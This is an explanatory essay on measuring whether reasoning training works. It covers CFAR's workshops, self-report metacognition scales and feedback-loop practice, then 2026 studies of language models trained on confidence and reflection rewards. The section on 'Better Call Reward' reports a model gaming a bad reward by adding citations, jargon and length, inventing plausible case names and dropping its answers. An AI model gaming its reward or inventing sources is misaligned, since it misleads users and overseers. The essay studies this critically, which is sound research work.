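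| Feels less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Belief in one's own ability to succeed | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Conversations about biases, flaws and strategies | 0.02 | No |
| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | No |
| Reasoning puzzle (the only performance question reported) | 0.19 | No |

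People reported feeling and working better, but their incomes, working hours and useful conversations had barely changed. These are also self-reports, but of things people can count, so a change in standards is less likely to affect them. However, a year is a short time to raise an income, and longer hours aren't necessarily a good thing. One concrete change was that the share of participants in a romantic relationship rose from 58% to 67%, which seems to explain why satisfaction with that part of life went up. Their average age was about 27, so some would probably have found partners anyway.

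The survey also tested four biases or errors in reasoning. In one question, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. The tempting mistake is to answer that nobody can tell without knowing whether Anne is married. Before the workshop 34% of people got this right, and afterwards 43% did.

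That is an improvement of 0.19 SD, the same as for happiness, but only the happiness result was significant because the two were measured differently. Everyone rated their happiness twice, so Keys could compare each person's two ratings. To avoid practice effects on the puzzle, he gave it to half the people before the workshop and the other half afterwards, so he had to compare two different groups of about 60. With groups that small, the share of right answers would have had to rise by about 25 percentage points to give CFAR a good chance of a significant result. Measuring the change in puzzle performance as precisely as the change in happiness would have taken roughly a thousand people.

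The questions on the other three errors (miscalibration, anchoring and being swayed by how a question is framed) showed no significant bias even when Keys pooled everyone's answers, which left no detectable bias for the workshop to reduce. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about whether participants reasoned better. Keys acknowledges the low power and says the study did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs.

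### Four objections and CFAR's answers

Keys discusses four ways in which the gains could be misleading, more candidly than most organisations would about their own product. The first is that people may have given the answers that sounded good. He argues that this tendency should be about the same in both surveys and so cancel out, except where the workshop changed participants' ideas about which answer is good. He names two such cases, planning for obstacles and having emotions that help, which belong to the two measures at the top of the table. Of the four items on approaches to projects, planning for obstacles was the one the workshop taught most directly, and it rose the most, by 0.48 SD. A real effect of the teaching would look like this, but people who had only learned what to aim for would answer in much the same way.

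Keys points out that a randomised control group would not have solved this. He preferred surveying participants' friends, and CFAR was still collecting those surveys when he wrote. Friends are a better check, although a participant may well have told them about the workshop.

Attrition is the next concern, since people who got nothing out of a workshop may not bother with its survey. If the 61 who didn't reply had not changed at all, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones, and 0.45 would shrink to 0.31. Keys considers this too pessimistic, though he notes that it isn't the worst case, because some people may have got worse. He made two checks, using a composite of the measures that had improved significantly:

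- The first tenth of people to reply had improved much more than the rest, but after that, late repliers had improved nearly as much as early ones. Extending the trend to people who never replied lowered the average gain only from 0.54 to 0.51.
- For the last two workshops, CFAR pursued the stragglers until 42 of 48 people had replied. The average gain was again 0.54.

The second check is more convincing because it doesn't assume that people who never reply resemble people who reply late. Together the two checks suggest that attrition added only a little. Keys built the composite from the measures that had gone up, so the 0.54 isn't an estimate of what a workshop achieves. He also scaled it by the spread of people's changes instead of their scores, so it can't be compared with the figures in the table.

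People may also have been improving anyway. Keys replies that happiness and emotional stability don't generally rise during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 SD a year. People who sign up for self-improvement may be unusual, so he also checked whether those who waited longer between the two surveys gained more, as they should have if they were growing steadily. The gap ranged from 190 to 564 days, and longer gaps didn't go with larger gains (the correlation was −0.05). This is good evidence against steady growth, but it doesn't rule out a one-time change that lasts, such as a new idea of what a good answer looks like or recovery from a difficult period.

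Such a recovery would be regression to the mean, and it is likely if people tend to book a workshop when they feel stuck. Keys notes that many participants sign up months ahead, so some of the recovery should be over by the time of the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff, without telling them why, whether people tend to arrive at a high or a low point. Five replied, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −10 (low) to 10 (high), but all five stressed that they were guessing, so this is weak evidence. A survey at sign-up and another just before the workshop would have shown directly whether people were already recovering.

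CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, admitting 15 applicants at random and using 17 others as controls. Income, happiness and exercise showed no visible improvement a year later, but with groups that small, the trial was likely to detect only differences of about one SD or more, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. According to Keys, the trial found significant gains on brief measures of emotional stability and belief in one's ability to succeed. He warns that a small study with many outcomes easily produces false positives and exaggerates whatever it finds. Both measures rose again in the larger survey, by 0.13 and 0.16 SD, so the changes are probably not just luck, though they are small and self-rated. CFAR had not written up the trial's full results by the time of the larger study because it thought them uninformative, a decision it later called a mistake.

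### Why CFAR never found a measure to steer by

In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, someone asked why CFAR didn't track every workshop with standard tests, such as personality scales and Raven's matrices. Keys replied that he regarded established scales as a "sanity check" that the workshop was doing something, but that they were no use for improving it. Results arrived months later, and it took several workshops to tell a change from noise. The scores also described the workshop as a whole, so they couldn't show whether a new version of one class was better than the old one. And CFAR didn't necessarily want a class just because it made people more conscientious.

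Raven's matrices at least measure performance, but Keys could imagine someone becoming a superb practical problem-solver with little or no change in their score, and another participant noted that almost every attempt to raise fluid intelligence by training has failed. These are sensible reasons not to use the test, but if every measure is rejected as not quite the right one, no result can count as evidence against the workshops. In 2016 CFAR instead surveyed its alumni, and its staff judged from the answers whether each person was now on a high-impact path, whether that path was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. By that standard, 18% had benefited. The figure depends on alumni's recollections of why their lives changed, and on how CFAR, which hoped to take some credit, interpreted them.

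CFAR could quickly judge a class by whether people liked it. Anna Salamon, who helped lead the organisation, describes the consequences in *Comment reply* (2022), which she labels as personal guesswork. In her account, classes survived if the staff believed in them and the students enjoyed them and seemed changed by them. Helping anyone make lasting progress on a problem in the outside world counted for much less. Checking for such progress is slow and often disappointing and does little to impress colleagues, so instructors who skipped it produced more popular material and attracted more attention.

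An instructor who keeps the exercises that get an enthusiastic response will end up with exercises that are good at getting one, even if nobody involved is cynical. Similarly, the school that kept the best of twenty reasoning exercises ended up with one that had scored well by luck. Some of the workshop exercises will also be useful, and Salamon thinks the workshops gave many people real value, partly by introducing them to each other.

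After a pause of about five years, CFAR announced two pilot workshops for November 2025 and January 2026, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, announced another for the following autumn. The 2025 announcement offers a refund to anyone who decides two weeks after returning home that the workshop wasn't worth it, which at least gives CFAR a reason to care what participants think after the excitement fades. It also lists what data to collect as an unsolved puzzle.

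### Do metacognition questionnaires predict performance?

CFAR wrote some of its own questions, but self-ratings have the same problem when psychologists design the questionnaire. The best-known questionnaire for metacognition is the *Metacognitive Awareness Inventory* (1994), in which people report their study strategies and how they plan and check their work. Such questionnaires are the most common way to measure metacognition in education, so many courses that claim to improve it rely on them.

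Katyal and Fleming (2024) point out in *The future of metacognition research* that questionnaires also rely on the insight they are meant to measure. Researchers can test how much this matters by giving the same people a questionnaire and a task.

For *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, Double (2025) wrote an eight-item questionnaire specifically about monitoring, with items such as "I know when I am performing well". It was good by the usual standards, because people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. He gave it to 179 people who, about four weeks earlier, had judged which of two boxes held more dots and solved a set of Raven's matrices. They had all rated their confidence in each judgement about the dots, and 87 had also rated their confidence in their answers to the matrices.

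*Performance-based metacognitive tests versus self-report* (De Araujo, Gomes and Jelihovschi, 2025) compared a standard questionnaire on how students regulate their learning with a test called Meta-Text. Each of the test's 18 questions describes an author who wants to write a text for some purpose. The student picks the sentences that would achieve that purpose, says whether she thinks her choice was right, and then looks for mistakes in the author's version. The 264 participants, who were Brazilian students and graduates, also reported their scores on the national university-entrance exam.

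The table shows how these questionnaires correlated with other measures. Two of the rows come from earlier meta-analyses that the two papers cite.

| Self-rated metacognition compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Observed metacognition of various kinds (23 studies pooled) | 0.22 |
| Academic performance (pooled studies) | 0.19 |
| Score on Meta-Text (de Araujo and colleagues) | 0.00 |
| How well confidence tracked right answers, matrices (Double) | −0.23 |
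| Metacognitive efficiency, dots (Double) | −0.11, not significant |
| Average confidence, dots (Double) | 0.30 |

Double concludes that people who rate themselves as good at monitoring tend to be worse at it. That may be a little too strong, because the negative correlations are small and appear on the simpler measures, which depend partly on how well people do the task. People with high self-ratings also solved fewer matrices. Efficiency, which corrects for performance, had no significant relationship with the questionnaire. The questions were about thinking in general and the tasks were very specific, which would weaken any real connection. It seems safer to say that the questionnaire measured general confidence more than monitoring.

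The other results are similar. In de Araujo and colleagues' study, only Meta-Text predicted exam scores. They also describe an earlier study at a Honduran university, where the Metacognitive Awareness Inventory predicted neither grades nor admissions test scores, while Meta-Text accounted for 14% of the variance in grades and 66% on the admissions test. The 66% is so high that Meta-Text may partly be a test of academic ability, since choosing the right sentences for a text takes good reading and reasoning, as does an admissions test. That is a reason to be careful with Meta-Text, but it doesn't make the questionnaires better measures.

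A questionnaire can also miss an improvement. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) evaluated a workshop that taught school pupils to be more critical when using an AI chatbot for a science task. Their behaviour during the task changed more clearly than their self-reports, and self-ratings on the junior version of the Metacognitive Awareness Inventory predicted neither their behaviour nor their results. The inventory covers thinking in general, so it might not pick up a change in how pupils use chatbots.

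Researchers still use such scales to score training. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) gave participants the same questionnaire several times, in a version for AI-assisted learning that nobody had yet validated. Its stated limitations include the possibility that participants' answers changed simply because they had become familiar with the questions.

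### Puzzles, puzzle skill and the day job

Someone who practises alone has no staff to please or course to sell, but she also has no control group and has to judge her own progress. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), Raymond Arnold, who works on the software behind LessWrong and writes there as Raemon, tried to design a better way to practise, one that would show fairly quickly whether it was working. He felt he had become somewhat better at thinking over the previous twelve years, but not obviously.

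He began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of physics puzzles that need little mathematics. His method has three feedback loops, one inside another:

1. Solve a puzzle, taking as long as necessary to be 95% sure of the answer. Check it, work out how to have solved it better, and choose the next puzzle.
2. Over many puzzles, ask whether one is getting better at them.
3. Over a longer period, ask whether one is getting better at one's job, and which exercises would help most with that.

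Each loop is a check on the one inside it. A person might enjoy her reflections on every puzzle and still find after fifty that she solves no more of them than before. Or she might become excellent at the puzzles without any benefit at work. The outer loops measure something closer to the target, but their results come more slowly and are harder to interpret.

Arnold describes this as a trade-off between concrete exercises and relevant ones. Memorising a list of biases or playing a calibration game gives a clear result but is far from most people's work. Progress in the work itself is what matters, but it may take years to see, and much of it depends on other things. He thinks CFAR started from its large, vague goal and took a step or two towards something measurable. He started with concrete exercises, then decided it was better to work from both ends. After some puzzles at his trial workshops,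 he would ask people which skills they wished they were better at in their jobs, and what exercise would train them.

One reader suggested judging feedback by its speed, noise and information content. Feedback on forecasts has little noise, but it can take months or years to arrive, and a yes or no contains very little information. Writing down the reasons for a forecast helps, because the outcome then tests a whole chain of reasoning instead of one number.

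In the inner loop, Arnold graded himself partly on whether he got the puzzle right, but mainly on whether he had learned something new about how to think. That is a reasonable way to direct attention but a weak measure of progress, because almost any evening's work will seem to have taught something. He also chose his own puzzles, so his share of right answers could rise because he was picking easier ones. Recording the answers and drawing the puzzles at random would make false gains in the middle loop much less likely.

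Another reader tried a version of the method on Snakebird, a puzzle video game they had partly completed years before. The aim was to plan every move before making the first. Arnold suggested writing notes on general principles instead of specific moves, to see whether they helped on a second attempt. This was easy to test because the player forgot solutions within minutes. After the first few ordinary levels, the player still could not solve the bonus levels, but after thirty levels they beat all six in about three days. This is an example of near transfer, though thirty levels of ordinary play might have helped as much.

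### Random order as a test

As a proper test, Arnold proposed gathering a large group for a few months and giving them hard problems from several very different fields, each taking a few hours to a few days. Everyone would get the same problems, but each person would get them in a different random order. While working, they would predict whether their current approach was going to succeed, and after each problem they would try to draw lessons that might apply elsewhere. The main question would be whether people do better on a problem when they get it late in the programme rather than early.

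Suppose 80 people are randomly split into two groups of 40, and one group gets a particular engineering problem in the first week while the other gets it in the tenth, so that nobody sits the same test twice. If 30% of the early group and 45% of the late group solve it, the difference is unlikely to be due to an easier problem or an abler group. If the late group had not yet seen any engineering, the difference would also be evidence of transfer from one field to another.

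Arnold also wanted a control group that didn't do the whole programme. He would need one because by the tenth week people may have become better at budgeting their time or guessing what sort of solution the organisers like, and neither is quite what he hopes to teach. If a third of the group has dropped out by then, the people who remain are probably the keenest. Randomising the order of the problems doesn't protect against that unless the analysis counts everybody who was assigned a late problem.

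The essay presents the design as a first draft. Arnold said he would regard the approach as failing and probably give up if six months' work hadn't produced exercises much better than physics puzzles. He started a practice club that November, and the following April he published a report on a workshop.

### Transfer, and problems without a clear goal

Arnold's main motive was to help people who do research on AI safety, where experts disagree even about what would count as progress. Several critics doubted that his method could help there. One argued that a feedback loop needs a goal, a way of telling how far off one is, and a way of getting closer. This suits an engineer with a product in mind. But Darwin set out on the Beagle assuming, like nearly all naturalists, that species never change. He could not have used feedback to tell whether he was getting closer to evolution, because he wasn't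 looking for it. In *Thinking Physics*, someone else has already found the right question, but finding it is most of the work at an early stage of a science.

The same critic worried that emphasizing feedback does harm. Early research on a problem can require someone to stay confused for years, with little to show other people. A person who insists on measurable progress may drop the problem or replace it with the nearest one that can be stated precisely. This would be Goodhart's law applied to the choice of problem. The measured progress would be real, but on something the person hadn't originally cared about.

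Another critic noticed that people who practise with tight feedback mostly work on trivial things, such as simple video games or science problems with known answers. He suspected that what they learn carries over mainly to other trivial problems. He also offered a counterexample to his own argument, the physicist Michael Faraday, who had excellent feedback from his experiments and equally good judgement about what to ask next.

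Arnold replied that he was writing about how to train for research, not how to conduct it. He agreed that physics puzzles were inadequate. But he thought that researchers were already drifting towards whatever gives clear results, and that the alternative on offer was to follow one's curiosity for years and hope to have good taste. He thought it was hard but possible to learn to invent better feedback for vague problems.

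He has a point about the alternative, since a person who measures nothing can also waste years without noticing. The doubt about transfer is harder to answer. Research on working memory gives little reason to expect skill at one kind of puzzle to transfer to distant tasks, although Arnold's reflections are meant to extract general lessons and dual n-back was not. One commenter felt torn between that research and the experience of using ideas from thermodynamics to design software. Such experiences are real, but people remember when an idea carried over and have no record of the times it could have but didn't.

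People also improve with age and experience. Another reader, who organises meetups, remarked that a ten-year-old who knows probability theory may beat one who doesn't at a card game, while both lose to a twenty-year-old with more practice and more money for cards. Anyone who starts a programme of exercises will probably find a year later that she has become better at something, whether or not the exercises helped.

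### When the score becomes the goal

Someone who wants to think better and uses a score to track her progress may also come to care only about the score. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason with the simple version instead. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker for her health and ends up caring about her step count.

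In the cases of coaching and cheating, people can still see the gap between the score and what it stands for. The Texarkana contractors knew they were teaching the answers, and a teacher who drills 3:4:5 triangles may well regret it. But someone whose values have been captured has lost the standard by which she would notice a gap, so she has no reason to look for one.

Suppose a woman takes up a calibration game because she wants to make wiser choices about her career, and a year later mostly wants a good score. One possible explanation of what went wrong is that the score was a poor proxy for wise choices, in which case a better measure would solve the problem. Nguyen argues that something would be wrong even if the game predicted wise choices perfectly, because a ready-made measure was never fitted to her own life, and by adopting it she gives up the work of deciding what matters to her.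 On this view, a more accurate game would only lead her to adopt its measure more fully.

For someone practising alone, the two answers call for different precautions. If the number is at fault, she should improve it or check it against another. If she has stopped deliberating, she needs to revisit periodically why she started and be prepared to drop the exercise. Arnold's outermost loop partly does this, since it includes questions about work she cares about for other reasons. It also helps that she designs her own exercises and can change them, unlike a pupil facing a state test.

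Training that works directly on a person's motives carries a further risk. Salamon observes that people who change how their minds work are tampering with the faculties they will later need to judge whether the change was good. One of her techniques at CFAR had people hold an internal dialogue between their gut expectations and their explicit reasoning until they reached a view that fit both. She modelled it on how mathematicians read a proof until the result seems obvious. But she admits that some workshops featured it prominently largely because it so often persuaded people to take the risks of AI seriously, an outcome she wanted.

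Salamon recalls using the technique with a man she calls Bob, who had burned out while working on AI safety and was afraid of doing so again. After the session he happily reported that he was no longer very worried, and a questionnaire at that point would have recorded a success. He went back to the work and burned out badly about a year later. Salamon now thinks the technique often helped people talk themselves into what they already wanted to believe.

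## Language models trained to report confidence and to correct themselves

Researchers can keep a copy of a language model from before the training and put the same thousands of questions to both versions. This comes close to showing what the model would have answered without the training, whereas nobody can find out what Bob would have decided without his session. Researchers can also train further copies with a different measure of success. They can record the proxy and the target separately at every step, which makes it unusually easy to see when the two diverge.

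### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, according to probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several responses to the same question, a program gives each one a score called the *reward*, and the training adjusts the numbers so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One common method compares each response only with the others in its group:

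$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for one response, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the first becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two stay about as likely as before. The reward is the proxy, and anything it leaves out can change in either direction during training.

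In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a bad reward to train Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded the model for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. They recorded whether its answers were correct but did not reward correctness. They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

| | Before training | After training |
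|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a yes-or-no answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Right, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The fall from 50% to 7% comes entirely from missing answers, not from worse legal reasoning. The instructions asked for the answer on the last line, and responses could not exceed 256 tokens. The reward kept rising with length past that limit, so most responses reached it and many probably lost their last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of tokens. Repeating the test with a higher limit would settle this.

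They also offer a proof that never answering is the best policy under such a reward, but it proves a weaker claim. A long response full of citations gets the same reward with or without "Answer: Yes" at the end, so the reward favors dropping the answer only when the length limit forces a choice between the answer and words that would raise the reward.

The experiment provides very little evidence about the quality of the reasoning. The 65.7% is based on about 35 answers, and in a smaller test the trained model got only one of five answers right. Before training, the model did barely better than a coin toss.

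Two attempts at an audit failed. The researchers designed a score to detect responses that sounded lawyerly but lacked substance. The score depended mostly on length, which the training was already pushing up, so it rose almost to its maximum and no longer distinguished one response from another. A second program checked whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names it found in one set of responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Only looking the cases up in a database could show whether they exist.

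Adding a reward for correct answers could help, but only if the reward is large enough. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while a typical response late in training scored about 1.0. The reward would have to exceed about 2 points for a short correct response to outscore a long empty one.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Stated confidence is much better to train on than citations, because a program can check it against the right answer. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. The model had to predict this number before answering, with a penalty based on the squared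 error. The test questions came from categories left out of training.

The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Some of the rise may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence. The untrained models wrote down a number, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity. A trained copy could no longer answer questions itself, so it was predicting how the original model would do rather than checking its own work as it answered.

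To find out what the training had taught, Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with a second quantity, how consistently a model gives the same answer. If it gives probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ to the M options, its consistency is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it always picks the same option. Suppose there are four options and a model gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the 97% option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

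In arithmetic, where the test questions were much like the training questions, one model's predictions of its own accuracy correlated at 0.99 with its actual accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. In medicine, where the test covered topics separate from those in training, such as ophthalmology, the predictions correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On many medical questions, the model predicted high accuracy even though it nearly always chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing.

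When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic, the models' predictions tracked their accuracy on other arithmetic questions but their consistency on science or medicine questions. At the level of individual questions, predictions were closer to consistency and further from accuracy the less a question resembled anything in the training set.

The models seem to have learned two things. The first was how often they were right on familiar kinds of question, which an outsider could also have learned by watching them. This is a kind of test-specific gain, though a useful one for anyone who will keep asking similar questions. The second was a more general signal, based on how much their answers vary. This signal is useful because a model that knows a subject well is usually right when its answers don't vary. But it gives no warning when the model repeats a common misconception every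 time, which is when a user most needs one. All ten models were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger models that work through a problem may do better.

### Does calibration trained on maths carry over to facts?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model only on maths problems and concluded that it had acquired a "transferable 'meta-skill'" that also worked on factual questions.

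At first they told the model how confident it had to be before answering, and set the penalty for errors to match. The model largely ignored the threshold. They then had it state a confidence *p* with each answer, and used the reward

$$R = v - (p - v)^2$$

where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a point for being right, minus the Brier penalty. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at 0% earns nothing, and a wrong answer at 100% loses 1.

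The reward needs the point for being right because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, a model that is right with probability *q* and honestly reports *q* as its confidence earns *q*² on average, so it always gains by answering better.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model, with no further training, on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions about obscure facts. In the table, *AUC* measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

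| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| After confidence training on maths | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The calibration error fell by nearly half to 0.46, about the level of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is still very poor. A model that is right 6% of the time can only have an error that large if its average confidence is around 50%. Assigning 6% confidence to every answer would give almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with the trained model's 0.34.

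The rise in AUC is better evidence of transfer, since lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't change it. Some of the rise might still come from a change in how the model uses the scale, as in the laboratory experiments with people. If a model rates nearly every answer "100%", its ratings barely distinguish one answer from another, and it can appear better at telling right answers from wrong ones once it spreads its ratings out. The results on facts also lack an active comparison group, which here would be a model trained on the same maths problems but rewarded only for correct answers. On a difficult maths test, that training alone raised AUC from 0.72 to 0.79, while training with the confidence reward raised it to 0.90.

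The two studies need not conflict. Yax and colleagues found some transfer too, in the tracking of consistency. If maths training taught Wu's model to lower its confidence when several answers seem about equally likely, this would also help with facts, because a model that hasn't learned a date will tend to give a different one each time. It would not help with a false date that the model gives every time. The results don't show which errors the model became less confident about. Wu's model also worked through each problem before rating its confidence, so it had more information than the models that had to predict in advance.

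One way to decide would be to calculate the AUC only on factual questions to which a model gives the same answer nearly every time. If it is close to 0.5, consistency is probably all that carried over. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) lists whether such skills are general or specific to a task as an unresolved question.

Consistency can also be the explicit goal of training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for stating a confidence that matched how often they repeated a claim when asked again. They trained on one dataset and saw improvement across ten tasks, which fits the finding that this signal generalizes well. They call this *faithful* calibration, to distinguish it from factual calibration. A model that gives the same wrong date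 in every sample is faithfully calibrated if it reports high confidence. The rating tells a user how consistently the model gives an answer, and the researchers included separate rewards for accuracy and factual calibration.

### Confidence about oneself or about the question

Good discrimination doesn't require self-knowledge, because some questions are hard for nearly every model. A model that detects these questions can report lower confidence on them without any information about its own abilities.

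Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether a model's confidence reflects knowledge of its own abilities in particular. They asked 20 models from several companies whether they could answer questions from six sets. When one model said yes and another said no, they checked whether the first did better on that question. The models' answers hardly ever predicted which would do better, and the small remaining effect disappeared after the researchers accounted for some models being better overall. A model's confidence predicted other models' results about as well as its own.

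The responses showed that models trained to reason had started to solve the maths problems when asked whether they could, which made maths look like an exception. That is a sensible way to find out, but it isn't the kind of self-knowledge the test was meant to measure. A single yes or no is also a crude measure, and the study used existing models without training them to report confidence.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict their own behaviour. A typical question was whether a change to the prompt would change the model's answer. In one case, inserting a misleading statement into a simple arithmetic problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine out of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

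If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can predict their effect with 95% accuracy by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how far a model beat the best constant guess. Reinforcement learning increased this margin in three families of models, and some of the improvement transferred to kinds of question not used in training. The improvement didn't consistently seem to come from special access to the model's own workings. A model can get better at predicting itself by learning how language models in general respond to misleading prompts.

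### The gain from reflection

Another habit that looks like good thinking is to answer, check the answer and correct it. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the improvement in accuracy from the first answer to the last, a natural way to score this habit, is a poor measure of progress.

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. Reflection repairs a share ρ of the wrong ones and breaks a share δ of the right ones. The final answers that are right consist of right answers that survived and wrong answers that the model repaired:

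$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-\delta) + (1-a)\rho = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)\,a$$

Subtracting *a* gives the gain from reflection:

$$\text{gain} = \rho - (\rho+\delta)\,a$$

The gain shrinks as first answers improve, because there are fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the figures are:

| First-answer accuracy | Final accuracy | Gain from reflection |
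|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | −0.04 |

The second model repairs and breaks answers at the same rates as the first and ends up right more often, yet its gain alone would suggest that its ability to reflect had almost vanished. In practice the gain would probably shrink even faster, since the errors that remain in a better set of first answers are likely to be harder to correct. The third model would be right more often if it kept its first answers.

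The formula also shows what different rewards encourage. If the reward is the gain itself, each extra percentage point of first-answer accuracy lowers the reward by 0.6 points in this example. The highest gain, 0.5, goes to a model that gets every first answer wrong and repairs half of them. Rewarding final accuracy is much safer, but an extra point of first-answer accuracy raises that reward by only 0.4 points, because reflection would have repaired many of the errors. Adding a bonus for each repair makes this increase smaller, and if the bonus is large enough, the reward falls as first-answer accuracy rises. Similarly, a teacher who gave marks for each mistake pupils found in their own drafts would put pupils who wrote good first drafts at a disadvantage.

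Lin and colleagues tested this on questions about videos. Their model looks at a sample of frames, gives an answer, and can then fetch more frames and revise it. The table shows the percentage of first and final answers that were right on three tests, with the gain in brackets.

| Test | Worked examples only | Reward for final answers, plus a bonus for repairs | CoFiRe, which also protects first answers |
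|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 60.4 → 60.1 (−0.3) | 60.3 → 60.8 (+0.5) | 64.2 → 64.5 (+0.3) |
| MLVU | 65.9 → 65.5 (−0.4) | 65.9 → 67.8 (+1.9) | 69.9 → 71.2 (+1.3) |
| LongVideoBench | 58.3 → 57.6 (−0.7) | 57.9 → 61.2 (+3.3) | 62.3 → 65.2 (+2.9) |

The ordinary reward, in the second column of figures, improved final answers by up to 3.6 points, so the model had learned something useful about revising. Its first answers didn't improve. Lin and colleagues call this "confidence erosion", where confidence means the accuracy of the first answer, but that accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, which is closer to no change than to erosion.

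Their own method, CoFiRe, rewards a correct first answer regardless of the revision. It scores the revision separately, with 1 point for correcting a wrong answer, −1.5 for breaking a right one and −0.2 for swapping one wrong answer for another. It also gives first answers more weight if their accuracy drops too low, and limits updates for reflection that would undo what the model has learned about answering. On all three tests, CoFiRe had the best final accuracy but a smaller gain than the ordinary reward, so choosing between the two by gain would have favored the less accurate method.

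The better results came from the first answers. On questions where the models fetched new frames, those trained either way repaired about 26% of their errors. Looking again at the same frames repaired only about 6%. The models chose which questions got new frames, so the two sets of questions aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that reconsidering an answer helps mainly when it brings in new evidence.

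Lin and colleagues trained only one model, once per method, so differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance. An advantage of three to four points in final accuracy on each of three tests is harder to attribute to chance. The ordinary reward included a bonus for repairs, so the comparison doesn't show how well a reward for final answers alone would have worked.

### Problems that nobody had solved

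Every score so far comes from questions whose answers people already knew. This is a serious weakness when testing language models, because their training data includes much of the internet and may well include the test. A model that has seen a solution can repeat it with convincing reasoning.

A model can't solve an open problem in mathematics by remembering the solution, because there is none to remember. Sounding impressive doesn't help it either, because mathematicians can check every step of a proof. In 2026, arguments or examples found with AI settled two famous conjectures, and these results are the best evidence in this area that a gain in reasoning can be real.

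In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does slightly better, with about

$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant C. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that this must be so for every arrangement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had proved him wrong. There are arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

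The idea is to find many different steps of length one and a set of points where any of these steps, taken from many of the points, leads to another point in the set. The number of pairs one unit apart is then at least half the number of such starting points times the number of steps. Erdős's grid uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1, and the number of available steps grows very slowly. The model instead used a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, in which the number of steps grows fast enough to add a fixed amount to the exponent.

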